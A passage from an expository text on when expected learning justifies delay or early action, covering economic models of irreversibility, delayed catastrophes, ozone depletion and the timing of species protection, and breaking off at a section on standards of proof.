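Sunk investment can't explain why the Ulphs found a case for smaller cuts. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) had already provided a general way to analyse such results. In his framework, a decision-maker takes a first step, sees a signal about an uncertain quantity, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes a second step. Epstein asked how the best first step changes if the signal will be more informative. One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their goals, would do at least as well with it as with the other.

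Let J(x, π) be the best expected result still available after a first step of size x, when the decision-maker holds beliefs π. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which is the value of making the first step slightly larger:

- If this slope is a convex function of beliefs, better information favours a larger first step.
- If it is a concave function, better information favours a smaller one.
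- If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular signals.

This is because better information spreads out the beliefs a decision-maker may end up with, without changing their average. Spreading them out raises the average value of a convex function, which curves upwards, and lowers the average value of a concave function, which curves downwards.

The valley is a simple example of this. Let p be the probability that the intact valley is worth 100. In the second period, having kept the valley is worth 100p − 60 more than having dammed it. If that figure is negative, the advantage is zero, because the government can still build the dam. At p = 0.5 the advantage is zero. If the government learns the truth, p becomes 1 or 0 and the advantage becomes 40 or 0, for an average of 20, the quasi-option value calculated earlier. As p increases, the advantage is flat at first and then rises, so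 it is convex in p, and better information favours keeping the valley.

Epstein proved a similar result for a planner who is deciding how much farmland to pave. He then applied the same mathematics to a producer who pays less for machinery ordered early but can't cancel the order. The producer should order less early if better information will arrive later. Like the two irreversibilities in climate policy, these cases favour restraint in different things, since the planner should limit damage and the producer should limit investment.

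The answer is less obvious in his example of household saving. A person spreads their wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on savings before the second decision. Money they spend is gone, which may be a reason to save more at first, but better information also makes them better off in future, on average, which is a reason to spend more now.

Which effect is stronger depends on the person's coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike proportional risks to their consumption. A person with a coefficient of one is indifferent between their present consumption and an even chance of doubling or halving it. Someone with a lower coefficient would take the gamble, and someone with a higher one would refuse it. Epstein found that the prospect of better information increases saving if the coefficient is below one, reduces it if the coefficient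 is above one, and makes no difference at exactly one.

Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem can't be used to determine whether learning favours larger or smaller emissions cuts. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But it finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. In Epstein's savings example, this reluctance is the same as a high coefficient of risk aversion.

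### Two effects of expecting to learn

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, identified the condition that decides the matter for pollution that accumulates. They wanted to know when economic theory supports the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay protection. In their model, a society chooses how much of a possibly toxic good to consume in each of two periods, c₁ and c₂. Its total welfare is

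u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v measure the welfare from consumption in each period and E is an average over what may happen. The share of the first period's consumption that is still toxic in the second is δ, so δc₁ + c₂ is the accumulated exposure. Each unit of exposure does damage x, which nobody knows at the start. Before choosing c₂, the society receives some evidence about x.

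Expecting better evidence has two opposing effects on current consumption, c₁. The first is the wealth effect. The society will make better choices in the second period, so it can expect to be richer then and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its later choices will also respond more strongly to what it learns, which makes its future consumption harder to predict today. A society that likes to keep a reserve against uncertainty will therefore consume less now, which Gollier and colleagues call the precautionary effect.

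The strength of the wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A, and the strength of the precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, P:

A = −v″ ÷ v′ and P = −v‴ ÷ v″

Here v′ is the value of an additional unit of consumption, v″ is how fast that value changes as consumption grows, and v‴ is how fast v″ changes. Risk aversion (A) measures how much a society dislikes risk. Prudence (P) measures how much more it wants to save when future risk increases. The prospect of better evidence later justifies consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion (P > 2A).

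If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, the value of an additional unit at consumption c is v′ = c^(−γ), so A = γ ÷ c and P = (γ + 1) ÷ c. P is greater than 2A when γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, that is, when γ is below one.

The dividing line is a coefficient of one, as in Epstein's savings example. A society that would refuse an even chance of doubling or halving its consumption has a coefficient above one. In this model, such a society should respond to the prospect of better science by polluting more now, unless irreversibility changes the answer. The aversion to risk behind that refusal seems cautious, but it also strengthens the wealth effect. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of the coefficient from 0.1 to 100, so measurement doesn't settle which side of the line real societies are on.

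The condition gives a complete answer for a family of welfare functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion, and for other functions if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. In all other cases, learning favours more caution in some examples and less in others.

Gollier and colleagues then made pollution irreversible by assuming that society can't remove it faster than it decays. Where their condition for caution holds, irreversibility strengthens the case for consuming less now. In their numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, first-period consumption fell as the expected evidence improved, from 10 to 4 when pollution was reversible and from 10 to less than 2 when it was irreversible. With a coefficient of one, better evidence made no difference until it was good enough for the limit on removing pollution to matter, and then it reduced consumption.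 With a coefficient of two, the effects worked against each other, and better evidence could reduce or increase consumption depending on how good it already was. Many climate models assume a coefficient of one, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why learning has little effect on policy in those models.

The prospect of more research does not, in general, justify either delay or early action by itself. A governing body that cites forthcoming research as a reason to delay needs further support, such as evidence that the response would be hard to undo and that a late response would work almost as well. If it cites that research as a reason to act early, it needs evidence that waiting would allow lasting harm or make the response much less effective. The body can investigate these claims, but it is much harder to establish how averse to risk it should be on behalf of everyone affected.

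These models also assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate whatever anyone does. If acting produces knowledge, the prospect of learning can be a reason to act. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that even people who doubt that human activity causes warming have a reason to cut emissions, since the result would help show what causes it. Raising emissions would also be informative, but harder to undo. The argument is sound in principle, but learning this way might take a long time. Ha-Duong noted that even the most extreme cuts proposed in the 1990s would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration by only 12 parts per million by 2020, out of an expected 400.

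Decision-makers acting separately may not adopt precaution even where it would be efficient. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or in response to a global pollution problem.

### From gradual pollution to a single catastrophe

The model by Gollier and colleagues fits asbestos or greenhouse gases, where harm grows with accumulated exposure and people can reduce their exposure once they know more. Its condition holds when there are only two possible outcomes, so it covers cases in which the damage per unit of exposure will prove to be either zero or severe. But it assumes that the evidence comes while action can still help, and with a single catastrophe the first conclusive evidence may be the event itself.

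Narain and Fisher modeled a catastrophe that permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. Waiting then has no option value, because people learn that the catastrophe is real only when it is too late to respond. In a second version, the world survives, and people find out whether the damage is high or low and can adjust. Option value therefore depends on whether a governing body can expect to learn from something other than the catastrophe, such as warning signs or a smaller event that it survives.

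The case for waiting also depends on whether the body can change the probability of the catastrophe, for example by cutting emissions. Narain and Fisher found that when people can reduce the risk, the case for limiting irreversible pollution is generally stronger and the case for holding back on sunk investment is weaker. An exception arises if the risk rises very steeply as pollution becomes more persistent. The society in the model may then do better to consume more now, because it gives less weight to a future that may never come. This is a poor guide for public policy, because it would let a body use a danger it had helped create as a reason to ignore that danger.

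If a single step could set off the catastrophe, such as releasing an organism that nobody could recall, the choice is more like the one about the valley. Epstein proved that when one option fixes all later decisions and the other leaves them open, the prospect of better information can never strengthen the case for the fixed one. This holds whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk, because information is useless to someone who has no decisions left to make. Expecting to learn more is then a good reason to hold back from the dangerous step.

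Epstein's proof doesn't apply when a governing body is deciding whether to pay for prevention, because neither choice leaves every later decision open. The body can't recover the money it spends, and if it waits, it may lose its chance to prevent the catastrophe.

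## When the catastrophe may already be under way

A governing body may lose its chance to prevent a catastrophe without noticing. Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, where melting may speed up dramatically once the climate passes some unknown temperature. The world might have passed that temperature in the 1970s or might still be below it, and nobody can tell because the melting lags so far behind the warming. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker the more recently people took the risky steps.

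### Hazard-rate and tipping-point models

Economists have mostly modelled catastrophes in one of two ways. In a hazard-rate model, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year depends only on the system's present state, such as today's temperature. Liski and Salanié compare the system to a machine that may break down under pressure. The machine's chance of failing tomorrow is the same whether it has run for a day or a decade, so its survival so far is no evidence of safety. It will eventually break, and a planner can only delay the breakdown or limit the harm.

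In a tipping-point model, the catastrophe strikes as soon as some quantity, such as temperature or total emissions, exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. If the temperature has risen by one degree and nothing has happened, the threshold must be higher than one degree, so staying at that level is safe. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel showed in 1994 that the best policy for a planner who has already gone further than was wise can therefore be to stop there, because going further would be dangerous and retreating would not reduce the risk.

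Ten quiet years are therefore no evidence of safety in the first kind of model and proof of it in the second. Neither kind fits Greenland, where a quiet decade should be some evidence of safety but can't prove it.

### An unknown threshold and a delay

Liski and Salanié connect the two approaches by adding a delay. In their model, a planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected with a virus. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay, and the planner can't tell when the threshold has been crossed. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on ice that gets thinner further from the shore. The ice gives way some time after the first crack, and the harm depends on how far out the skater is by then.

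The probability that no catastrophe has occurred by time t, judged from the very beginning, is

p(t) = 1 − F(M) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(S))) dF(S)

where the integral covers every possible threshold S below M. The terms are:

- M is the highest level the stock has reached so far.
- F(M) is the prior probability that the threshold lies below M, so 1 − F(M) is the probability that the stock has never crossed it.
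- T(S) is the date when the stock first passed the level S, so t − T(S) is the time since then.
- α is the yearly rate at which triggered catastrophes occur, which makes the mean delay 1 ÷ α.
- The exponential term is the probability that a catastrophe triggered at T(S) has still not occurred.

The integral adds up that last probability over all the thresholds the stock may have crossed, giving each one its prior weight. The formula therefore has one part for safety and one for luck that may not last. Liski and Salanié call the second part's share of the total the "legacy of the past":

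π = 1 − (1 − F(M)) ÷ p(t)

This is the probability that a catastrophe is on its way, given that nothing has happened yet.

Suppose a single step had a 20 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, and the mean delay between a crossing and the resulting catastrophe is ten years. If the threshold was crossed, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that the catastrophe had not occurred two years later. The overall probability of two years without a catastrophe is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82, or about 0.964, and the case in which the threshold was crossed accounts for 17 per cent of that total. Those two years lower the estimated probability of a crossing only from 20 to 17 per cent, because they are almost as likely after a crossing as without one. The estimate falls to about 8 per cent after ten years without a catastrophe and about 1 per cent after thirty.

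In the earlier example of a threat, the response was worth its cost at any probability above 6.25 per cent. If that response still worked after a crossing, the probability would take about 13 quiet years to fall below that level.

These figures depend heavily on the delay. If it averages 50 years instead of ten, the probability is still 12 per cent after thirty quiet years. The model also assumes that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of occurring each year, however long it has been pending, an assumption Liski and Salanié say they chose to keep the mathematics manageable. If every delay instead lasted exactly 40 years, the probability would still be 20 per cent after thirty quiet years. A governing body that cites a quiet record as evidence of safety therefore needs some independent knowledge of how long the harm would take to appear.

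Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a related case in which passing the tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe. There too, the absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence that the tipping point is farther away than previously thought.

### Fast growth

An absence of observed harm is also weaker evidence of safety if the stock grew quickly. Suppose again that the stock has reached a level with a 20 per cent prior chance of being past the threshold, and that the mean delay is ten years. But suppose now that it reached that level gradually, with each year of growth adding the same amount to that chance.

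| Growth up to the present | Chance that a catastrophe is on its way |
|---|---|
| Over the past 30 years | 7% |
| Over the past 20 years | 10% |
| Over the past 5 years | 16% |

All three histories end at the same level with no visible harm. In the fastest, most of the steps are too recent for their consequences to have appeared.

As long as growth continues, it can stay ahead of the evidence of its effects. If each year of growth adds one percentage point to the chance of having crossed the threshold, and a crossing takes ten years on average to become apparent, the chance of an undetected crossing climbs towards ten percentage points. Doubling the speed of growth doubles that figure. A governing body can reduce it only by slowing or stopping growth for long enough to see the effects of earlier steps.

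### Whether to pull back or carry on

A planner who fears that a catastrophe is under way might pull back to limit the harm, or might decide that the damage is done and carry on. Both can be right. The revised version of *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026) sets out when. A planner who has been letting the stock grow, and is deciding where to stop for good, should stop where

ν = α ÷ (α + δ) × [(1 − π)ρD + πD′]

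On the left, ν is the net benefit of a slightly larger stock if there were no catastrophe. On the right is the expected harm from the same small increase:

- D is the loss from a catastrophe.
- ρ is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, if the stock hasn't crossed it already.
- D′ is how much the next unit adds to the loss when a catastrophe occurs.
- δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. With a rate of 3 per cent and a mean delay of ten years, the fraction in front is 0.77, because the harm comes later than the benefit.

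If the stock has not crossed the threshold, another step risks triggering the whole loss. If it has, another step can't trigger anything new, but it may make the coming loss worse. The legacy, π, determines the weight on each possibility.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the next step has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Without discounting, the step's expected loss is 20 if the planner is sure that nothing is under way. Now let π, the probability that the catastrophe is already under way, be 17 per cent. If the step would add only 5 to a loss already under way, its expected loss falls to about 17, and the planner has less reason to hold back. If it would add 60, the expected loss rises to about 27.

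Liski and Salanié call the first response fatalism. A planner who can do little to reduce the coming loss should enjoy the benefits of growth while they last. The more likely it is that a catastrophe is pending, the further the planner should let the stock grow. They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. A planner who gives great weight to production would let infections rise to 50 on the model's scale if sure that no collapse was under way, and to 110 if sure that one was.

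In a second simulation, the planner gives more weight to preventing deaths, and infections have already reached 230. The best policy begins with a complete lockdown. This can't undo a threshold crossing that has already happened, but it means that fewer people will be infected if the health system does collapse. It also stops infections from reaching new levels, so each month without a collapse is evidence that past levels didn't trigger one. As the planner grows more confident of this, the lockdown eases, and infections eventually return to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level of infections.

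The planner ends by accepting the level that once alarmed it because the health system has by then survived long enough to show that this level is probably safe. The planner's values never changed, although an outsider might think the government had panicked and then given up.

Pulling back is justified only if the legacy is large enough. Liski and Salanié analyse this for a carbon budget, an unknown limit on total emissions, when past emissions already exceed the level at which a planner sure of having crossed no threshold would stop. Suppose each unit of emissions brings a benefit of 5 and adds 50 to the eventual loss, with the same delay and discount rate as before. The planner should then cut exposure if the legacy is above 13 per cent and otherwise hold steady. In the single-step example, the planner should cut after two quiet years, when the legacy is 17 per cent, but not after ten,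 when it is 8 per cent.

Fatalism is justified in fewer cases than it may seem. Even if further steps add nothing to a loss already under way, a legacy of 17 per cent leaves 83 per cent of the original reason for caution, because the threshold probably still lies ahead. Liski and Salanié find a version of the carbon budget in which, above a critical legacy, the best policy is to emit without limit and trigger the catastrophe for certain. But that version assumes that another unit of emissions is always worth as much as the first, which is hard to believe of any real economy.

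To justify fatalism, a governing body also needs evidence that restraint would no longer reduce the harm. Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy may explain why Sweden's Covid-19 restrictions were lighter than Finland's and Norway's, but they didn't measure what officials in those countries believed. In their model, the planner can change only the stock. A real government could also add hospital beds or build sea walls, and these measures may be most valuable when a catastrophe is already on its way.

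### When research moves beliefs the wrong way

In these models the planner learns slowly but reasons from a correct description of the world. Real scientists' descriptions may omit something important. In 2008 the climate researchers Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster called it "negative learning" when new technical information moves scientific beliefs away from the right answer over time.

They showed how this can happen even to people who apply Bayes' rule correctly. They took a standard model of the climate and the economy and added a feedback that strengthens warming once the temperature has risen by one degree. Each decade, they updated estimates of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide using a version of the model without the feedback. When the true sensitivity was three degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the estimates settled on a figure that was too high, because the sensitivity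 had to account for warming that the feedback caused. The forecasts of future warming were still too low, and forecasts for a century ahead got worse between 2000 and 2080 despite the new data.

Cutting emissions too little because of these forecasts had an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. A hidden feedback that weakened warming led to excessive cuts, at an expected cost of only $10 billion. The two feedbacks differed in strength, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier finding that waiting too long tends to cost more than a false alarm.

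Even free evidence can do harm if the body misjudges its reliability. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent threat, following the 80 per cent test reduced the expected loss from 70 to 49. Suppose the test relies on a model that leaves out the mechanism behind the threat, so that it comes back positive 20 per cent of the time whether or not the threat is real. A body that trusts this test will decide not to act four times in five, and its expected loss will be 94, compared with 70 if it had acted without testing.

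### The ozone layer

The best-known case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in aerosol sprays. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, in 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina published the first warning that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned them as aerosol propellants. The forecasts then became less alarming. In March 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 per cent, and in February 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 per cent, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) announced the first reduction with the words "Estimates Halved".

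In October 1984 a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40 per cent springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Negotiators signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer the following March but failed to agree on worldwide limits on CFCs. Farman's group published its finding two months later.

Most models used to forecast ozone depletion had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles high in the atmosphere, which modellers assumed were too slow to matter. Researchers had been measuring the rates of reactions between gases more accurately, but this only refined an incomplete model. In *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), Crutzen and Oppenheimer warn that science is most likely to mislead policy makers in this way when observations are few and models of a complex system are simple.

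The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the academy forecast the eventual global loss if emissions stayed constant, whereas Farman's group measured the loss in one region in one season. But later observations showed that losses at middle latitudes were also larger than the models had predicted. The effect of the falling estimates on policy is less clear. They gave governments that preferred to wait an argument for doing so, but industry also opposed regulation, and several governments, especially the American one, were reluctant to regulate anyway.

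Damage to the ozone layer was well under way while the forecasts were improving. *Antarctic ozone depletion between 1960 and 1980*, a comparison of observations and chemistry–climate models, separates human-caused losses from natural variation. In the models, between 26 and 50 per cent of the human-caused loss up to 2000 had happened by 1980. An estimate from observations is 56 per cent.

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen regarded how quickly the hole developed as typical of a system crossing a threshold. The early losses suggest that part of the delay was in detection. So does the observation in Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* that the decline closely follows the rise in CFCs. Satellites were also recording low values before Farman published. NASA's team did notice them, contrary to a popular story that the climate science blog RealClimate corrects, but it didn't begin processing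 the readings from October 1983 until August 1984.

A governing body can shorten this kind of delay, but not the time an ice sheet takes to melt. *Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) credits the discovery of the hole to the British Antarctic Survey's many years of careful, systematic measurements, which revealed a clear trend. Those measurements didn't depend on the forecasting models, so they could show a loss that the models could not predict.

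## How long to study before protecting a species

Wildlife agencies also depend on long series of measurements, but a species can die out while an agency is still collecting them. Extinction is permanent, so an agency that studies for too long can't correct the mistake. Because agencies face this kind of decision for hundreds of species, several groups of researchers have calculated when study should stop.

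In practice, study often goes on for a long time. American and Canadian law requires governments to protect a threatened species' critical habitat, the area it needs to survive or recover. Martin, Camaclang and colleagues (2016), in *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters*, report that by 2015 the United States had identified this habitat for 45 per cent of its listed species and Canada for 13 per cent. Some of the delay is political, and they note that people who benefit from it often lobby for more research to postpone protection.

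### Two years of surveying in South Africa

Grantham, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge*, studied how long to survey before protecting habitat. They used the Protea Atlas, a database of where proteas, a family of flowering shrubs, grow in South Africa, which took a decade to compile. They simulated an agency that started with none of this data and gained more each year, while unprotected habitat continued to disappear. They then compared the results of different survey periods over 20 years.

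Surveying proteas for more than two years rarely improved either their representation in protected areas or their survival across the landscape. If the agency waited too long, it could sometimes have done better by skipping the survey and using a habitat map it already had.

In the Protea Atlas Project, ten times as much data changed the choice of sites surprisingly little, reducing the number of map squares needed to conserve the species only from 55 to 51. But proteas are a favourable case because they stay where they are and a planner who misses one good site can often protect another, which isn't possible for an animal with only one remaining population.

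### Abalone and koalas

The northern abalone is a shellfish found on the Pacific coast of North America. Canada closed its abalone fishery in 1990, but the population has not recovered, largely because of poaching. Martin and colleagues modelled the abalone in a national park in British Columbia over 50 years. In the model, the agency first carries out surveys to improve its map of critical habitat. At some point it switches permanently from surveying to protecting the habitat it has mapped so far, which cuts poaching there by 75 per cent. The population dies out if its density falls below 0.15 abalone per square metre.

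Nobody knew how quickly the map would improve, so the researchers tried five learning curves. On some, most of the knowledge came within five years, and on others it came slowly at first. They ran the model 10,000 times for each curve to find the date for switching from study to protection that gave the highest average density. They describe this as the date by which protection must begin to avoid an unacceptable risk of extinction, although the model doesn't set a limit on that risk.

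When poachers took 10 to 30 per cent of the abalone each year, the agency did best to start protecting them between the third and seventh years if learning was quick at first. If learning was slow, it needed to study for 10 to 14 years. At 40 per cent, the agency had little time to study regardless of how quickly it learned, and at 50 per cent the population collapsed however long the agency studied.

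Camaclang, Chadès and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the optimal amount of time to spend learning*, reduced the problem to a formula that doesn't need a population model. If an agency studies for t years and then protects, the share of the original habitat it saves is

s(t) = β^(1/a(t)) × e^(−λt)

The first factor is the share of the habitat that the map correctly identifies, and the second is the share that still exists. The terms are:

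- β is the share of unsuitable land that the agency is willing to protect by mistake.
- a(t) is the accuracy of the map after t years. It starts at 1, when the map is no better than guesswork, and rises to about 10.
- λ is the proportion of the habitat that disappears each year.

The Koala Coast in Queensland lost about 4.7 per cent of its koala habitat between 1997 and 2003, or 0.8 per cent a year. Suppose the agency there accepts a β of 20 per cent. If it acts at once, it can only guess which areas are habitat, so it protects 20 per cent of the habitat. On one of the quicker learning curves, its best option is to study for nearly nine years, after which it can protect 75 per cent of the original habitat. If it studied for 30 years, it would have a better map but would protect only 66 per cent, because more of the habitat would be gone.

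The formula gives these study times for the same β. For the abalone, Camaclang and colleagues treated poaching as if it were habitat loss.

| Yearly loss | Learning quick at first | Learning steady | Learning slow at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (koala) | 4 to 9 years | 28 years | 22 to 29 years |
| 10% (abalone, light poaching) | 1 to 2 years | 4 years | 4 to 5 years |
| 30% (abalone) | 7 to 12 months | none | none |
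| 50% (abalone, heavy poaching) | 5 to 8 months | none | none |

If learning starts slowly, the agency should study for longer when the losses are small, because it can wait for the knowledge. When the losses are large, it should not study at all, because it would learn too little in the first years to make up for them. Koalas are specialised leaf-eaters, so Camaclang and colleagues think the faster learning curves are more likely to apply to them.

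An agency that doesn't know how quickly it will learn can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong. When 1 per cent of habitat is lost each year, an agency that assumes quick learning when learning is slow may miss up to 29 per cent of the original habitat, compared with 14 per cent for the opposite mistake. When 10 per cent is lost each year, the first mistake may miss up to 4 per cent and the second up to 18 per cent. It is therefore safer to study for longer when habitat is lost slowly and for less time when it is lost fast.

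Both models assume that the agency can't revise its decision once it has protected an area. This is often realistic, because changing a legal boundary is expensive and controversial. But an agency that could adjust boundaries cheaply would have less reason to wait.

### When waiting pays

Iacona, Possingham and Bode (2017) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline*. Hugh Possingham also worked on the protea, abalone and koala studies, so this isn't a disagreement between rival schools of thought.

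Researchers modelled spending on forest birds in South Australia's Mount Lofty Ranges and Paraguay's Atlantic Forest. Both regions have an extinction debt, meaning that past damage will eventually cause more species to die out unless managers restore some of the forest. In both, the best plan included substantial delays before managers acted, and it achieved more in less time than spending the money immediately.

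Waiting helped because the money became more useful. The University of Queensland's *Biding time could improve conservation outcomes* (2017) lists investment, capacity building, monitoring and research as ways to gain from a delay. Suppose a fund grows by 5 per cent a year while the good each dollar can do falls by 2 per cent a year. After ten years, the fund can achieve about a third more than at the start. If the good each dollar can do falls by 10 per cent a year instead, the fund can achieve only 57 per cent as much as at the start.

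The studies differ in what improves during the delay. In the protea, abalone and koala models, only knowledge improves, and Camaclang and colleagues assume that the money for protection will be available whenever the agency wants it. Iacona and colleagues also include interest on unspent money and growing capacity. The studies also differ in how quickly losses occur and whether managers can still act afterwards. Poachers can take half of an abalone population in a year, whereas the delayed extinctions that follow habitat loss, known as extinction debt, usually take much longer. Managers can still replant cleared land after a delay, but they can't protect habitat that was destroyed in the meantime.

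An agency that wants to rely on the forest result therefore has to show that its money, skills or knowledge are growing faster than its opportunities are shrinking. Many can't, because their funders require them to spend money as soon as they receive it. An agency that postpones a decision without investing or training anyone gets none of these benefits.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common in 1984, but surveys by the bat scientist Lindy Lumsden and others in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline. Australia listed the bat as endangered in 2001. In 2004 it adopted a recovery plan that called for monitoring and research into the cause of the decline.

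Officials knew about the bat's decline, according to the papers of the Threatened Species Scientific Committee (2009), which advises Australia's environment minister. A 2005 assessment estimated that the bat's numbers and range had fallen by about 75 per cent in ten years, and that it would be extinct by 2008 if the trend continued. Two scientific societies wrote to the minister that year. He replied that reversing the decline required identifying the threat. The government paid for more research.

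*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 2006 scientists urged the minister to capture the remaining bats and keep them safe while research continued. That September, the committee agreed that captive breeding might become necessary, but wanted resources to go first to finding or stopping the cause of the decline. In early 2007, researchers estimated that 500 to 1,000 bats remained. In May 2008, the parks agency commissioned Lumsden to advise on captive breeding.

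She reported in January 2009 that perhaps fewer than 20 bats were left. She recommended an emergency capture and a ten-year breeding programme, at an estimated cost of $4.9 million, and warned that the species would otherwise be extinct by June. On 3 February the committee concluded that extinction in the wild was almost inevitable, but that immediate captive breeding was too risky. It recommended a review of threats to all the island's wildlife, and a trial on a related mainland bat to show within three months that keepers could catch and look after it. The minister, Peter Garrett, accepted this advice on 16 February.

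On 28 June 2009 the review's expert group recommended capturing the pipistrelles as soon as practicable, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August searchers found only one bat, which they couldn't catch. Its last recorded call was on 26 August.

The committee had serious reasons to hesitate. Nobody knew why the bats were dying, a handful of animals might not be enough to found a colony, and the money might have done more good if spent on the island's wildlife as a whole. Experts also disagreed about whether the bats could be kept alive for breeding. Garrett said nobody knew how, while Lumsden's report concluded that experience with related species was sufficient.

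These reasons don't justify the delay. A three-month trial that began after mid-February could not finish before mid-May, when, by Lumsden's forecast, the bats would have only weeks left. Capturing them also didn't require knowing the cause of the decline, just as evacuating people in Guadeloupe didn't require knowing what was happening under the volcano. Captivity would have removed the bats from the threat, whatever it was, although keepers would have needed to understand it before releasing any.

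If the bats were almost certain to die in the wild, the risk of killing some during capture was also a weak reason to leave them there. The expense was a better objection, but it was a reason to reject the programme rather than postpone it. Martin and colleagues accept that doing nothing might have been the right choice, given how many species need help, but they object that nobody appears to have decided to do nothing.

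*Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (Brown, Tambyah and colleagues, 2022) calculates when managers should take an entire wild population into captivity. In its model, managers lose confidence in protecting a species in the wild each year that protection fails. After n failed years, they put the chance of success in the next year at 1 ÷ (n + 2), so after three failures it is one in five. If captivity had a 75 per cent chance of working and a captive population was valued at two-thirds of a wild one, managers should have captured the pipistrelles six years before the population reached zero.

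Brown and colleagues chose those values as plausible illustrations and did not intend to second-guess past decisions. Their method can also raise a false alarm. Following it would have meant removing the northern hairy-nosed wombat from the wild in 1985, the year its numbers began to recover. Capture itself has sometimes been disastrous. In 1924 government scientists in South Australia tried to rescue the last 14 known toolache wallabies and accidentally killed ten of them, and the species was extinct by 1939.

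### The orange-bellied parrot

The orange-bellied parrot, which breeds in Tasmania and winters on the Australian mainland, came close to the same fate. A 1981 survey found it on the brink of extinction, and in 1983 governments, scientists and conservation groups formed a recovery team. The team began breeding parrots in captivity in 1986 and had about 170 by 2009. It had released 264 captive-bred birds by 2006, but they did not establish a viable wild population.

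In March 2010 the team's analysis showed that the parrot would probably die out in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population with wild birds and began work within a day. It soon captured two juveniles, then another 21 during the next breeding season. By 2012, when Martin and colleagues published their comparison, the parrot had avoided extinction "at least for now".

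They attribute the difference mainly to leadership. The parrot's recovery team had the necessary expertise, governments trusted its recommendations, and its plan specified how to use the monitoring results. The scientists who knew the pipistrelle best could only advise, and it was unclear who was accountable for a decision to wait.

This explanation is plausible, but the parrot decision was easier than the bat decision. The parrot team had 24 years' experience of captive breeding, so in 2010 it only had to expand an existing programme. Arguably, its most valuable step was starting that programme in 1986 without understanding the threats to the parrot. Australian officials had also announced the failure of the bat rescue six months before they faced the parrot decision, which may have made them quicker to agree.

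The two cases show that an agency can measure a decline for 15 years and still lose the species, and that a team can act quickly without understanding the threat. They don't show that an earlier capture would have saved the pipistrelle, which Martin and colleagues concede may have been beyond saving. Readers also can't use them to separate the effect of leadership from that of experience with captive breeding or the appeal of a brightly coloured parrot. Lumsden and others who had worked on the two species helped to write the comparison, so it is well informed but not independent. Martin and colleagues call for a systematic analysis of many more cases.

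### A catastrophe without repeated trials

An agency responsible for hundreds of species can adopt a rule that works well on average and accept that it will sometimes lose one. It can give up on one species to save several others with the same money. A governing body facing a single global catastrophe can't balance a failure against successes elsewhere. It also can't count on a fund that grows while it waits, because the catastrophe might destroy the fund and the institutions that would spend it.

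Conservation researchers also have some basis for their learning curves. In the abalone study, Martin and colleagues compared theirs with the accuracy of habitat maps for 16 bird species and four mammals. But they acknowledge that decades of monitoring have revealed very little about how fast surveys improve knowledge of what a species needs. A body facing a new kind of global threat has no comparable earlier cases, so it would mostly be guessing how soon research will give a useful answer.

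The rate of loss may be an even bigger problem. Agencies could measure how fast koala habitat was disappearing and how many abalone the poachers were taking. A sudden catastrophe has no such rate to measure beforehand, and if the harm takes decades to appear, as it may with the Greenland ice sheet, the observed loss can be close to zero until it is too late. When the rate of loss in Camaclang and colleagues' formula is zero, the best policy is to study for as long as possible. A body that used only observed losses could therefore calculate that it should keep studying until the catastrophe began.

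## How strong the evidence must be

If a governing body can't measure losses in advance, it needs another way to decide when it has enough evidence. Legal systems handle this with a standard of proof and a burden of proof. The standard is how strong the evidence must be before a body may or must act. The burden determines who has to supply the evidence, and therefore who loses if nobody does.

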